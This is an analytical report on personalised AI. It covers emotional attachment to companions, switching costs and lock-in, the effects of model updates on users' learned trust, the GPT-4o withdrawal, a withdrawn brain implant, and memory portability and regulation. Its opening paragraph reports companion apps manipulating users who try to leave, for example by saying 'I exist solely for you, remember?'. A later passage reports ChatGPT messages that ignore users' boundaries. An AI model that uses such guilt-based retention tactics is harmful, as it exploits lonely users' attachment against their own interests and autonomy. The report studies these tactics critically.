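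Some companies also make leaving harder on purpose. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to say goodbye. One companion said, "I exist solely for you, remember?" De Freitas argues that such messages make users feel responsible for the AI, so leaving means abandoning something that seems to need them as well as giving up a source of comfort. On this theory, these tactics should work better on people whose attachment has grown through personalisation, but nobody has tested this.

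### What self-selected samples can show

Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and also contacted people who had posted publicly about their AI relationships. This is a sensible way to find people with an unusual experience, but it cannot show how common the experience is. For example, an app might have 10,000 users, 100 of whom feel unable to leave. If 50 of those 100 post about their companion, and so do 50 of the other 9,900, then half the people a researcher finds through the posts will feel unable to leave, compared with 1% of all users.

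The interviews show that these things happen and suggest how. Most participants also shared screenshots or chat histories, so the evidence of what the companions wrote does not depend only on memory. Even in this group, six of the 16 relationships had ended.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) uses a larger collection of chats but has a similar limitation. Nguyen, Li and colleagues studied 114 conversations, excluding role-play, donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They looked for behaviour that might indicate unhealthy emotional reliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the AI's judgement. At least one example appeared in 63.2% of conversations, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Signs of actual harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations.

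People who donate intimate chats may differ in either direction from those who refuse. All the donors used companion apps, so Nguyen and colleagues could not compare them with similar people who used a less personalised AI or none.

### Why the trials and the interviews differ

Five days is short for a relationship, and time may be part of the explanation, especially for assistants that people use for years. But Kirk's trial lasted four weeks and still found little effect of memory. Four of the 16 relationships in Chen and Hiniker's study had lasted only one to three months, so strong attachments can evidently form within months.

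Another possibility is that a summary in a prompt is too weak a form of personalisation. But participants noticed it, and most commercial assistants also personalise by adding text to the prompt, so the trials are closer to ordinary products than this suggests. Real products do have more data to draw on, such as years of chats, email and calendars.

The objection is stronger for systems that learn from a user's ratings. Fine-tuning on ratings made the PRISM-X models act more like a friend, and a friendlier manner increased attachment in Kirk's trial. Personalisation could therefore increase attachment indirectly, by teaching the AI to be as friendly as its user likes. Neither memory trial could have detected this, because the researchers in both trials fixed the AI's manner in advance.

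Trial participants also differed from companion users. They were paid to talk to an assigned chatbot, while companion users had chosen theirs, often because they wanted a relationship. De Freitas reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. ChatGPT also has memory, so memory alone is not enough to produce that closeness.

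Averages can also hide a strong effect on a few people. If memory raised closeness by three points in one person in a hundred and did nothing for the rest, the group's average would rise by 0.03 points. A trial with about 330 people in each group could not detect that, and each group would include only about three such people.

This last explanation seems to fit the trial results best. Being remembered by an AI for a month probably adds little to the effect of talking to it for most people, but it might add a great deal for a small number who are lonely or looking for a partner. The existing trials cannot rule that out. A better test would recruit people who already use AI companions heavily and switch off memory for a randomly chosen group, with safeguards in case they became distressed.

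### Limiting attachment through design

Developers can influence attachment most directly through an AI's manner, and models have become friendlier. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, and scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. In the trial, attachment peaked at 0.5 on a scale where 0 was unmodified Llama and 1 was the most relationship-seeking version. The typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. Making such a model somewhat friendlier would therefore probably increase attachment, although making it extremely friendly would put people off.

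Models can also encourage people to look elsewhere for support. In Fang's study, automated classifiers labelled about 23% of ChatGPT's messages in text mode as reminding users of the value of human connection, and about 15% as suggesting social activities. These messages did not stop people who discussed personal topics from coming to prefer AI more, though the shift might have been larger without them. The classifiers also labelled 14% of messages with the expressive voice as ignoring users' boundaries, compared with 3% in text. The study used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

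Lawmakers have concentrated on companion apps. According to Shi and colleagues, a California law signed in October 2025 requires providers of companion chatbots to be open about what the chatbots are and to protect vulnerable users. Shi and colleagues want such rules to clearly cover general assistants too, and to cap how much an AI remembers between emotional conversations. The case for including general assistants is fairly strong, because the shift in preferences occurred with ordinary ChatGPT. There is less support for the cap, since neither trial of memory found much effect on attachment. A cap would also frustrate people who don't want to explain a bereavement again in each conversation.

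Operators who worry about attachment have the simpler option of choosing a more professional tone, which several major providers offer. In Kirk's trial, people rated the relationship-avoiding models just as helpful as the friendly ones and found them more engaging as the weeks passed. An analyst could therefore keep an assistant that remembers the details of the forecasts but ask it to stop behaving like a friend.

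## What makes a personalised AI hard to change, replace or lose?

Attachment is only one reason people stay with an AI. An analyst with no feelings for the assistant may still keep it when a better one is available, because getting the new one to work as well would take weeks. The provider can also change or withdraw the assistant, forcing the analyst to start again.

### What it costs to leave

Leaving a personalised AI is hard for four reasons. The operator loses what the AI knows about them and can no longer use what they have learned about the AI. They have to rebuild any work that depends on it, such as templates and links to other software, and they may also miss the AI itself.

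Suppose a rival assistant costs the same as the analyst's current one but would be worth £15 a month more to them. The analyst looks a year ahead and values an hour of their time at £25.

| What the analyst would have to replace or give up | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's notes on the analyst and the job | 3 hours of explaining | £75 |
| The analyst's knowledge of where the assistant fails | 6 hours of extra checking | £150 |
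| Templates and links to other software | 4 hours of rebuilding | £100 |
| The familiar assistant itself | – | £20 |
| Total | | £345 |

The rival would be worth only 12 × £15 = £180 more over the year, so the analyst turns it down. Someone choosing between the two for the first time would take the rival, so this is lock-in.

The current provider can exploit the difference. If it raises its price by p pounds a month, the analyst still stays as long as

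12 × (15 + p) < 345

which allows a rise of up to £13.75 a month. The provider could instead save money by running a cheaper model that makes the assistant worse by the same amount. The analyst would probably find that harder to notice than a price rise.

Competition limits how far a provider can raise its price. If it charges everyone the same, a price rise will lose it new customers, who have no notes to leave behind. It can raise prices more freely if it can charge long-standing customers more, and the size of each person's user model is a fairly good guide to which customers those are. But a rival could still offer the analyst a discount of more than £165 to switch.

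Some of these obstacles grow with the size of the team. Ten colleagues who share an assistant need to move its notes only once, but each of them has to learn where the new one fails. They also have to switch together, so one reluctant member can delay the other nine. Losing skills makes people dependent on AI in general more than on one provider. An analyst who can no longer forecast alone can't easily work without an assistant, even if it's still possible to switch to a different one.

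### Better models, worse decisions

An operator who never leaves can still lose part of what they have learned, because the provider may replace the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes new mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make the wrong decision for some of them.

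To measure this problem, Bansal and colleagues define a *compatibility score*:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the analyst's assistant gets 80 out of 100 forecasts right, and the analyst has learned exactly which 80. The analyst accepts those 80, makes the other 20 forecasts alone and gets 15 of them right, for a total of 95. The table compares two updates that each raise the assistant's own score to 85.

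| | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|
| Old correct answers that are still correct | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Old mistakes that are now correct | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Compatibility score | 100% | 90% |
| Analyst and assistant, while the analyst keeps the old habits | 95 | 87 |
| Analyst and assistant, once the analyst knows the new model | 96 | 96 |

After the incompatible update, the analyst gets eight fewer forecasts right per hundred until they learn where the new model fails. From then on, they get slightly more than one extra forecast right per hundred compared with before the update. It would therefore take about 640 later forecasts to make up the loss from each hundred made with the old habits.

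When both versions are accurate, the score can be high even if the old version made none of the new version's mistakes. In the hospital example, the new version makes two mistakes per hundred patients. If the old version got both of those patients right, the score would be 93/95, or 98%, which is the lowest possible for those two levels of accuracy. A developer also needs to find out whether the new mistakes occur in cases that users no longer check.

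### Testing an update on people

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with an online game in which paid workers judged whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer each time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average:

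0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0

To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, after which Marvin failed only on small blue squares. For others, the update introduced mistakes on objects that Marvin had previously got right.

Workers who got the compatible update earned more than those who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, while workers who got the incompatible update earned less. The results of the incompatible-update group later stabilised as they learned the new pattern.

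The game was deliberately artificial. Nobody could become an expert at it, whereas an experienced analyst might notice that a forecast looked wrong. But the workers found out after every round whether they had been right. An analyst may wait a month, so relearning could take much longer in a real job.

The researchers also simulated updates to programs that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. They trained each old version on 200 examples and each new one on 5,000, which is probably a bigger change than most product updates involve. The new versions performed better, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%.

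Their remedy is to change what the developer trains the model to minimise:

training penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

λ sets the extra penalty for a mistake on a case that the old version got right. If λ is 1, such a mistake counts double. Raising λ makes the new model more compatible with the old one, with little loss of accuracy at first but more as λ increases. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, partly because those probabilities were unreliable.

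This method transfers only partly to assistants like ChatGPT. A forecast turns out right or wrong, but there is no single correct way to write a summary for the finance director. A developer could count how often the operator would accept the work of each version of the assistant without editing it. An update can also break a template by changing the layout, even if every answer stays correct.

Personalisation might make compatible updates easier in one respect. Bansal and colleagues distinguish updates that introduce no new errors from updates that introduce none where a particular user trusts the AI. They expected the second kind to be difficult for a system with many users, because the developer would have to track each person's mental model. A personalised assistant already has some of that information in its record of what the operator checks and accepts. Until providers use that record,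 an analyst could keep 50 old forecasting tasks with known results and test each new version on them. This would take an hour or two and show where the analyst's old habits had become unsafe.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models people could choose in ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The company withdrew the model from ChatGPT for most users in February 2026.

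ChatGPT keeps its memories when the model is replaced, so the people who complained had mainly lost the old model's familiar manner and the use of what they had learned about working with it. This is consistent with the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which an AI's manner affected attachment far more than its memory did.

The complaints can't show how many people were attached to GPT-4o, but they show that a company can install a model it considers better and leave some users feeling worse off. OpenAI restored the old model only for subscribers, so free users who wanted it back had to pay. A provider can earn money from attachment this way, whether or not OpenAI intended to.

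### The NeuroVista implant

A ChatGPT user can at least try another chatbot, but Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had no comparable alternative when she lost her brain implant. She had received it in 2010, aged 49, in a trial run with the Seattle company NeuroVista. The magazine article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes how a surgeon laid a strip with 16 electrodes on the surface of her brain and ran wires under her skin to a device in her chest. The device sent her brain signals to a unit she carried, which showed a red light when a seizure was likely.

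After the device had recorded about six of Leggett's typical seizures, the researchers tuned the prediction algorithm to her brain's patterns. It could then warn her about 15 minutes before a seizure, giving her time to take a drug that prevented it. She had been having about three seizures a month, according to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*, and had none during the trial.

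Leggett said of herself and the device, "We were calibrated together," and "We became one." With it, she could drive and see people, and felt she made better decisions.

NeuroVista spent $70 million on the technology and the trial, failed to find more investors and closed in 2013. The implant's battery lasted only three years, and with the company gone, nobody would be there to help with a flat battery, a broken wire or an infection. Leggett tried to buy the device, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it. She was the last participant to have her implant removed, and her seizures came back.

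Researchers including the philosopher Frederic Gilbert interviewed Leggett over six years for the case report *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), which describes lasting traumatic harm after the removal of her device. When a journalist visited her in 2020, Leggett wept and said she missed it.

The return of her seizures is not dependence, because she had them before the trial. Her grief might count as dependence if it left her worse off than she would have been without taking part. Her case alone can't show whether it did, because nobody knows how those years would have gone without the implant.

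Her experience was also unusual, since the device worked remarkably well for only three of the ten people who completed the trial. Another participant, Hannah Galvin, hated hers from the start and felt as if someone else were inside her head. It correctly predicted as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, far more than she or her doctors had suspected, and the constant warnings contributed to a return of her depression. She was very relieved when it was removed. So a device can be accurate and adapted to one person's brain without that person coming to feel that it is part of them.

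### Did Leggett agree to the removal?

Some participants in such trials agree in writing that the device will be removed when the study ends. If Leggett did, on one view she lost nothing anyone had promised her.

Published accounts of the implant's removal differ. The case report, as quoted by the Miami Herald, says that the company "dismissed the objections and resistance" of its patient. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* reports that Leggett was grateful for everyone's sympathy, that they let her keep the implant as long as possible, and that the company's failure made removal inevitable. These accounts are compatible, since the people involved may have been kind to her and still have left her no acceptable choice.

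Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*, call the removal unwanted for this reason. If she had refused, she would have been left with an unsupported implant that could harm her. They argue that losing it violated her rights to control her own mind, to be free from mental harm and to remain psychologically the same person over time. They say this holds whether the implant was part of her mind or only something her mind relied on, so their argument does not depend on the disputed theory of the extended mind.

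Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, distinguish whether consent was valid when given from whether it still has authority years later. Someone can validly agree to an implant and its eventual removal, but cannot know beforehand what living with the device will be like. A device may quickly come to feel like the user's own. One brain-computer interface user they quote said that a robotic arm became "my arm" on about the second day of training. Zhao and Lin argue that the earlier agreement should not settle whether a surgeon may remove a device that has since become part of how the person acts.

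One objection is that people make agreements so that others can rely on them later. Many other medical experiences also change people, and nobody thinks this cancels every earlier promise. Zhao and Lin reply that doctors do not normally hold a competent patient to an earlier statement if the patient has changed their mind.

That is a convincing reason not to operate on someone who refuses, but a much weaker reason to require somebody to keep the device working. A patient can prevent the implant's removal by withdrawing consent, but will still need someone to provide a new battery. Marcello Ienca, who also worked on the case report, has said that removal without consent should be allowed only when it is medically necessary, but it may soon become necessary if nobody maintains the implant.

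The case report also argues that the removal violated the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The charter does not govern a trial in Australia, so this is better understood as a moral argument than a legal one.

### Who should maintain an implant?

Before the first implant operation, someone needs to plan for the company's possible failure. The international guidelines that Cassinadri and Ienca cite call for trial participants to keep access to treatments that helped them. But sponsors and researchers have no legal duty to maintain an implant unless the trial agreement requires it, and it usually doesn't.

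*Recommendations on post-trial responsibility in implantable neural device research* (Higgins, Blakely and colleagues, 2026) presents 11 recommendations from a panel of 24 experts convened to improve practice in Australia. One is that participants should learn before they join whether removing the device is part of the plan, who would pay for it and what care would continue afterwards. Another is that trial insurance should state whether it covers harm that occurs after the trial.

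All 11 recommendations passed the panel's 80% threshold, but only 14 people voted in the final survey, and nobody on the panel had used such an implant. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that people still disagree about how much support participants are owed. Most of the recommendations concern planning and disclosure. Better disclosure would have prepared Leggett for losing her implant but would not have let her keep it.

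Some guidance also protects people who want to keep a device. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* says that participants who withdraw from a study may refuse to have the device removed. Zhao and Lin likewise want leaving the research and giving up the implant to be separate decisions, and they propose regularly asking participants again about removal.

Practice seems to lag behind. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* reports that research ethics committees in the Netherlands do not often discuss removing implants, although they did discuss letting participants choose to keep the device in the two brain-computer interface studies they reviewed. A review of the wider literature, *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, found that 83% of studies gave complications as a reason for removal, while few reported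 users' views.

The issue is becoming more pressing as these devices leave the laboratory. In March 2026 China approved an implanted brain-computer interface that helps people with paralysis move their hands, the first such approval for routine clinical use anywhere. Zhao and Lin note that Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an implant. They worry that hospitals will remove implants by default unless there is an equivalent arrangement for keeping them.

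A stronger safeguard would require companies, before a trial begins, to set aside enough money to maintain each implant for some years if the company fails. This would have addressed Leggett's problem more directly than any consent form. But it would make early trials more expensive, and some useful ones might never start.

### Moving the memory

Changing assistants is easier for an analyst, because much of what the old assistant has stored is text, which tools such as Google's can already import.

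*The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes a Human Context Protocol, in which the user would control a single memory that many assistants and apps could consult. Each entry would be readable and would show its date, source and degree of certainty. When an app requested information, a permission service would check what the app was allowed to see. Another program would select only the entries needed for the task, and a log would record the access.

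The report gives the example of Alice, who switches from one maths app to another. She gives the new app access to her maths results and learning preferences, so it starts at the right level on the first day. Her later results go back into her own record. The analyst could similarly give a new assistant access to the meaning of "the old model" but not to a medical appointment.

The protocol is a workshop design that has not been tested at scale. Earlier attempts to give people their own data stores did not catch on widely, partly because users had to run the storage themselves and few apps could use it. Stanford HAI expects language models to help, since people can now describe their preferences and permissions in ordinary language. But the companies best placed to build such a memory also gain most from keeping it to themselves. Stanford HAI warns that switching costs will rise if a few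 of them end up controlling it.

The EU's data protection law and California's privacy law help somewhat by giving people rights to take their data elsewhere. That data is of little use if no other assistant can interpret it, and according to Stanford HAI, the tools that would make these rights useful do not yet exist at scale.

A file that is easy to move can also carry mistakes to a new assistant. In the ChatGPT records that Dash and colleagues studied, 9% of memory entries had weak support or none. At that rate, an analyst with 200 notes would transfer about 18 doubtful ones, and the new assistant would have no access to the conversations behind them. Stanford HAI therefore wants any standard to separate what users have said about themselves from what a model has inferred, and to let users see and correct the inferences. These measures would be especially useful for notes that record an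 operator's mistaken belief without the assistant's correction.

### What an export leaves behind

In the worked example, a perfect import would save the analyst the £75 of explaining. The remaining £270 is more than the £180 the rival offers, so the analyst would still stay. The provider could still raise its price by up to £7.50 a month.

The largest remaining difficulty in switching is the analyst's mental model of the old assistant. The analyst knows that it mishandles public holidays and has learned to trust it on ordinary weeks. The new one may forecast Easter well and ordinary weeks in August poorly. An analyst who keeps the old habits will check the wrong forecasts, as the workers did after Marvin's incompatible update. A smooth import could make this worse, because an assistant that already uses the right names and formats seems familiar before the analyst has any reason to trust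 it.

Trained parameters don't transfer between models either. The soft tokens in the PRISM-X experiment, for example, are numbers fitted to one model and would be useless in another. The same is true of the player embeddings in the chess programs.

The examples behind those numbers can be transferred, however. If the analyst could export every pair of answers they had compared and which one they chose, a new provider could train its own user model on them. Stanford HAI prefers exports that preserve meaning to exports of raw logs. That makes sense for facts and goals, but the raw choices may be more useful for preferences that nobody has put into words.

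### Notice and old versions

Advance notice takes little effort to give and helps with what an export cannot transfer. If the old and new versions run side by side for a month, the analyst can give both the same tasks and learn where the new one fails while the old one is still available. For someone who is attached to an assistant, notice at least allows time to prepare.

Providers could also explain what has changed. Bansal and colleagues see value in this but doubt that it is enough. Developers may update too often for people to keep retraining, and it is often impossible to summarise the changes in a way people can understand. Telling users how confident the AI is in each answer could also help, but only if that confidence is reliable.

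Keeping old versions available indefinitely would protect operators best, but it would cost the provider money and leave people using models with known faults. An operator can avoid relying on the provider by running an openly available model on their own computers, where nobody else can withdraw it. They would then have to maintain it themselves, and it would gradually fall behind newer models.

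### The case for light rules

Some people think these risks call for little new regulation. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that personalisation mostly gives people more control over their lives. ITIF says people have far more information and choice than they can handle, so a tool that remembers what they want helps them do more of what they want. It adds that people dislike repeating themselves. ITIF wants governments to "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself".

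ITIF supports this with the history of radio tags. Campaigners once warned that shops would use tags on products to track their customers everywhere, but companies ended up using them mainly for purposes such as stock control, road tolls and hotel keys. ITIF also cites studies that found less investment in European technology start-ups after the EU's data protection law took effect, and argues that large companies can absorb the cost of strict rules more easily than small ones. Rules that drive out small rivals would increase lock-in by leaving operators with fewer assistants to switch to.

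ITIF's case is weaker where it relies on people continuing to use and pay for personalised services despite saying that they worry about privacy. Continued use and payment are reasonable evidence of a benefit if people can easily leave. In the worked example, though, the analyst keeps paying for an assistant they would not choose if they were starting again, and would keep paying even if the price rose. A regulator who looked only at continued use would wrongly conclude that the analyst was satisfied.

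ITIF does support data portability so that people do not become "unnecessarily locked in", and it wants regulation to be proportionate to the risk. For an office assistant, that could reasonably mean requiring little more than a working data export and fair notice of changes. Waiting for harm before regulating makes much less sense for an implant, because the patient may already have lost the device by the time a regulator sees the harm.
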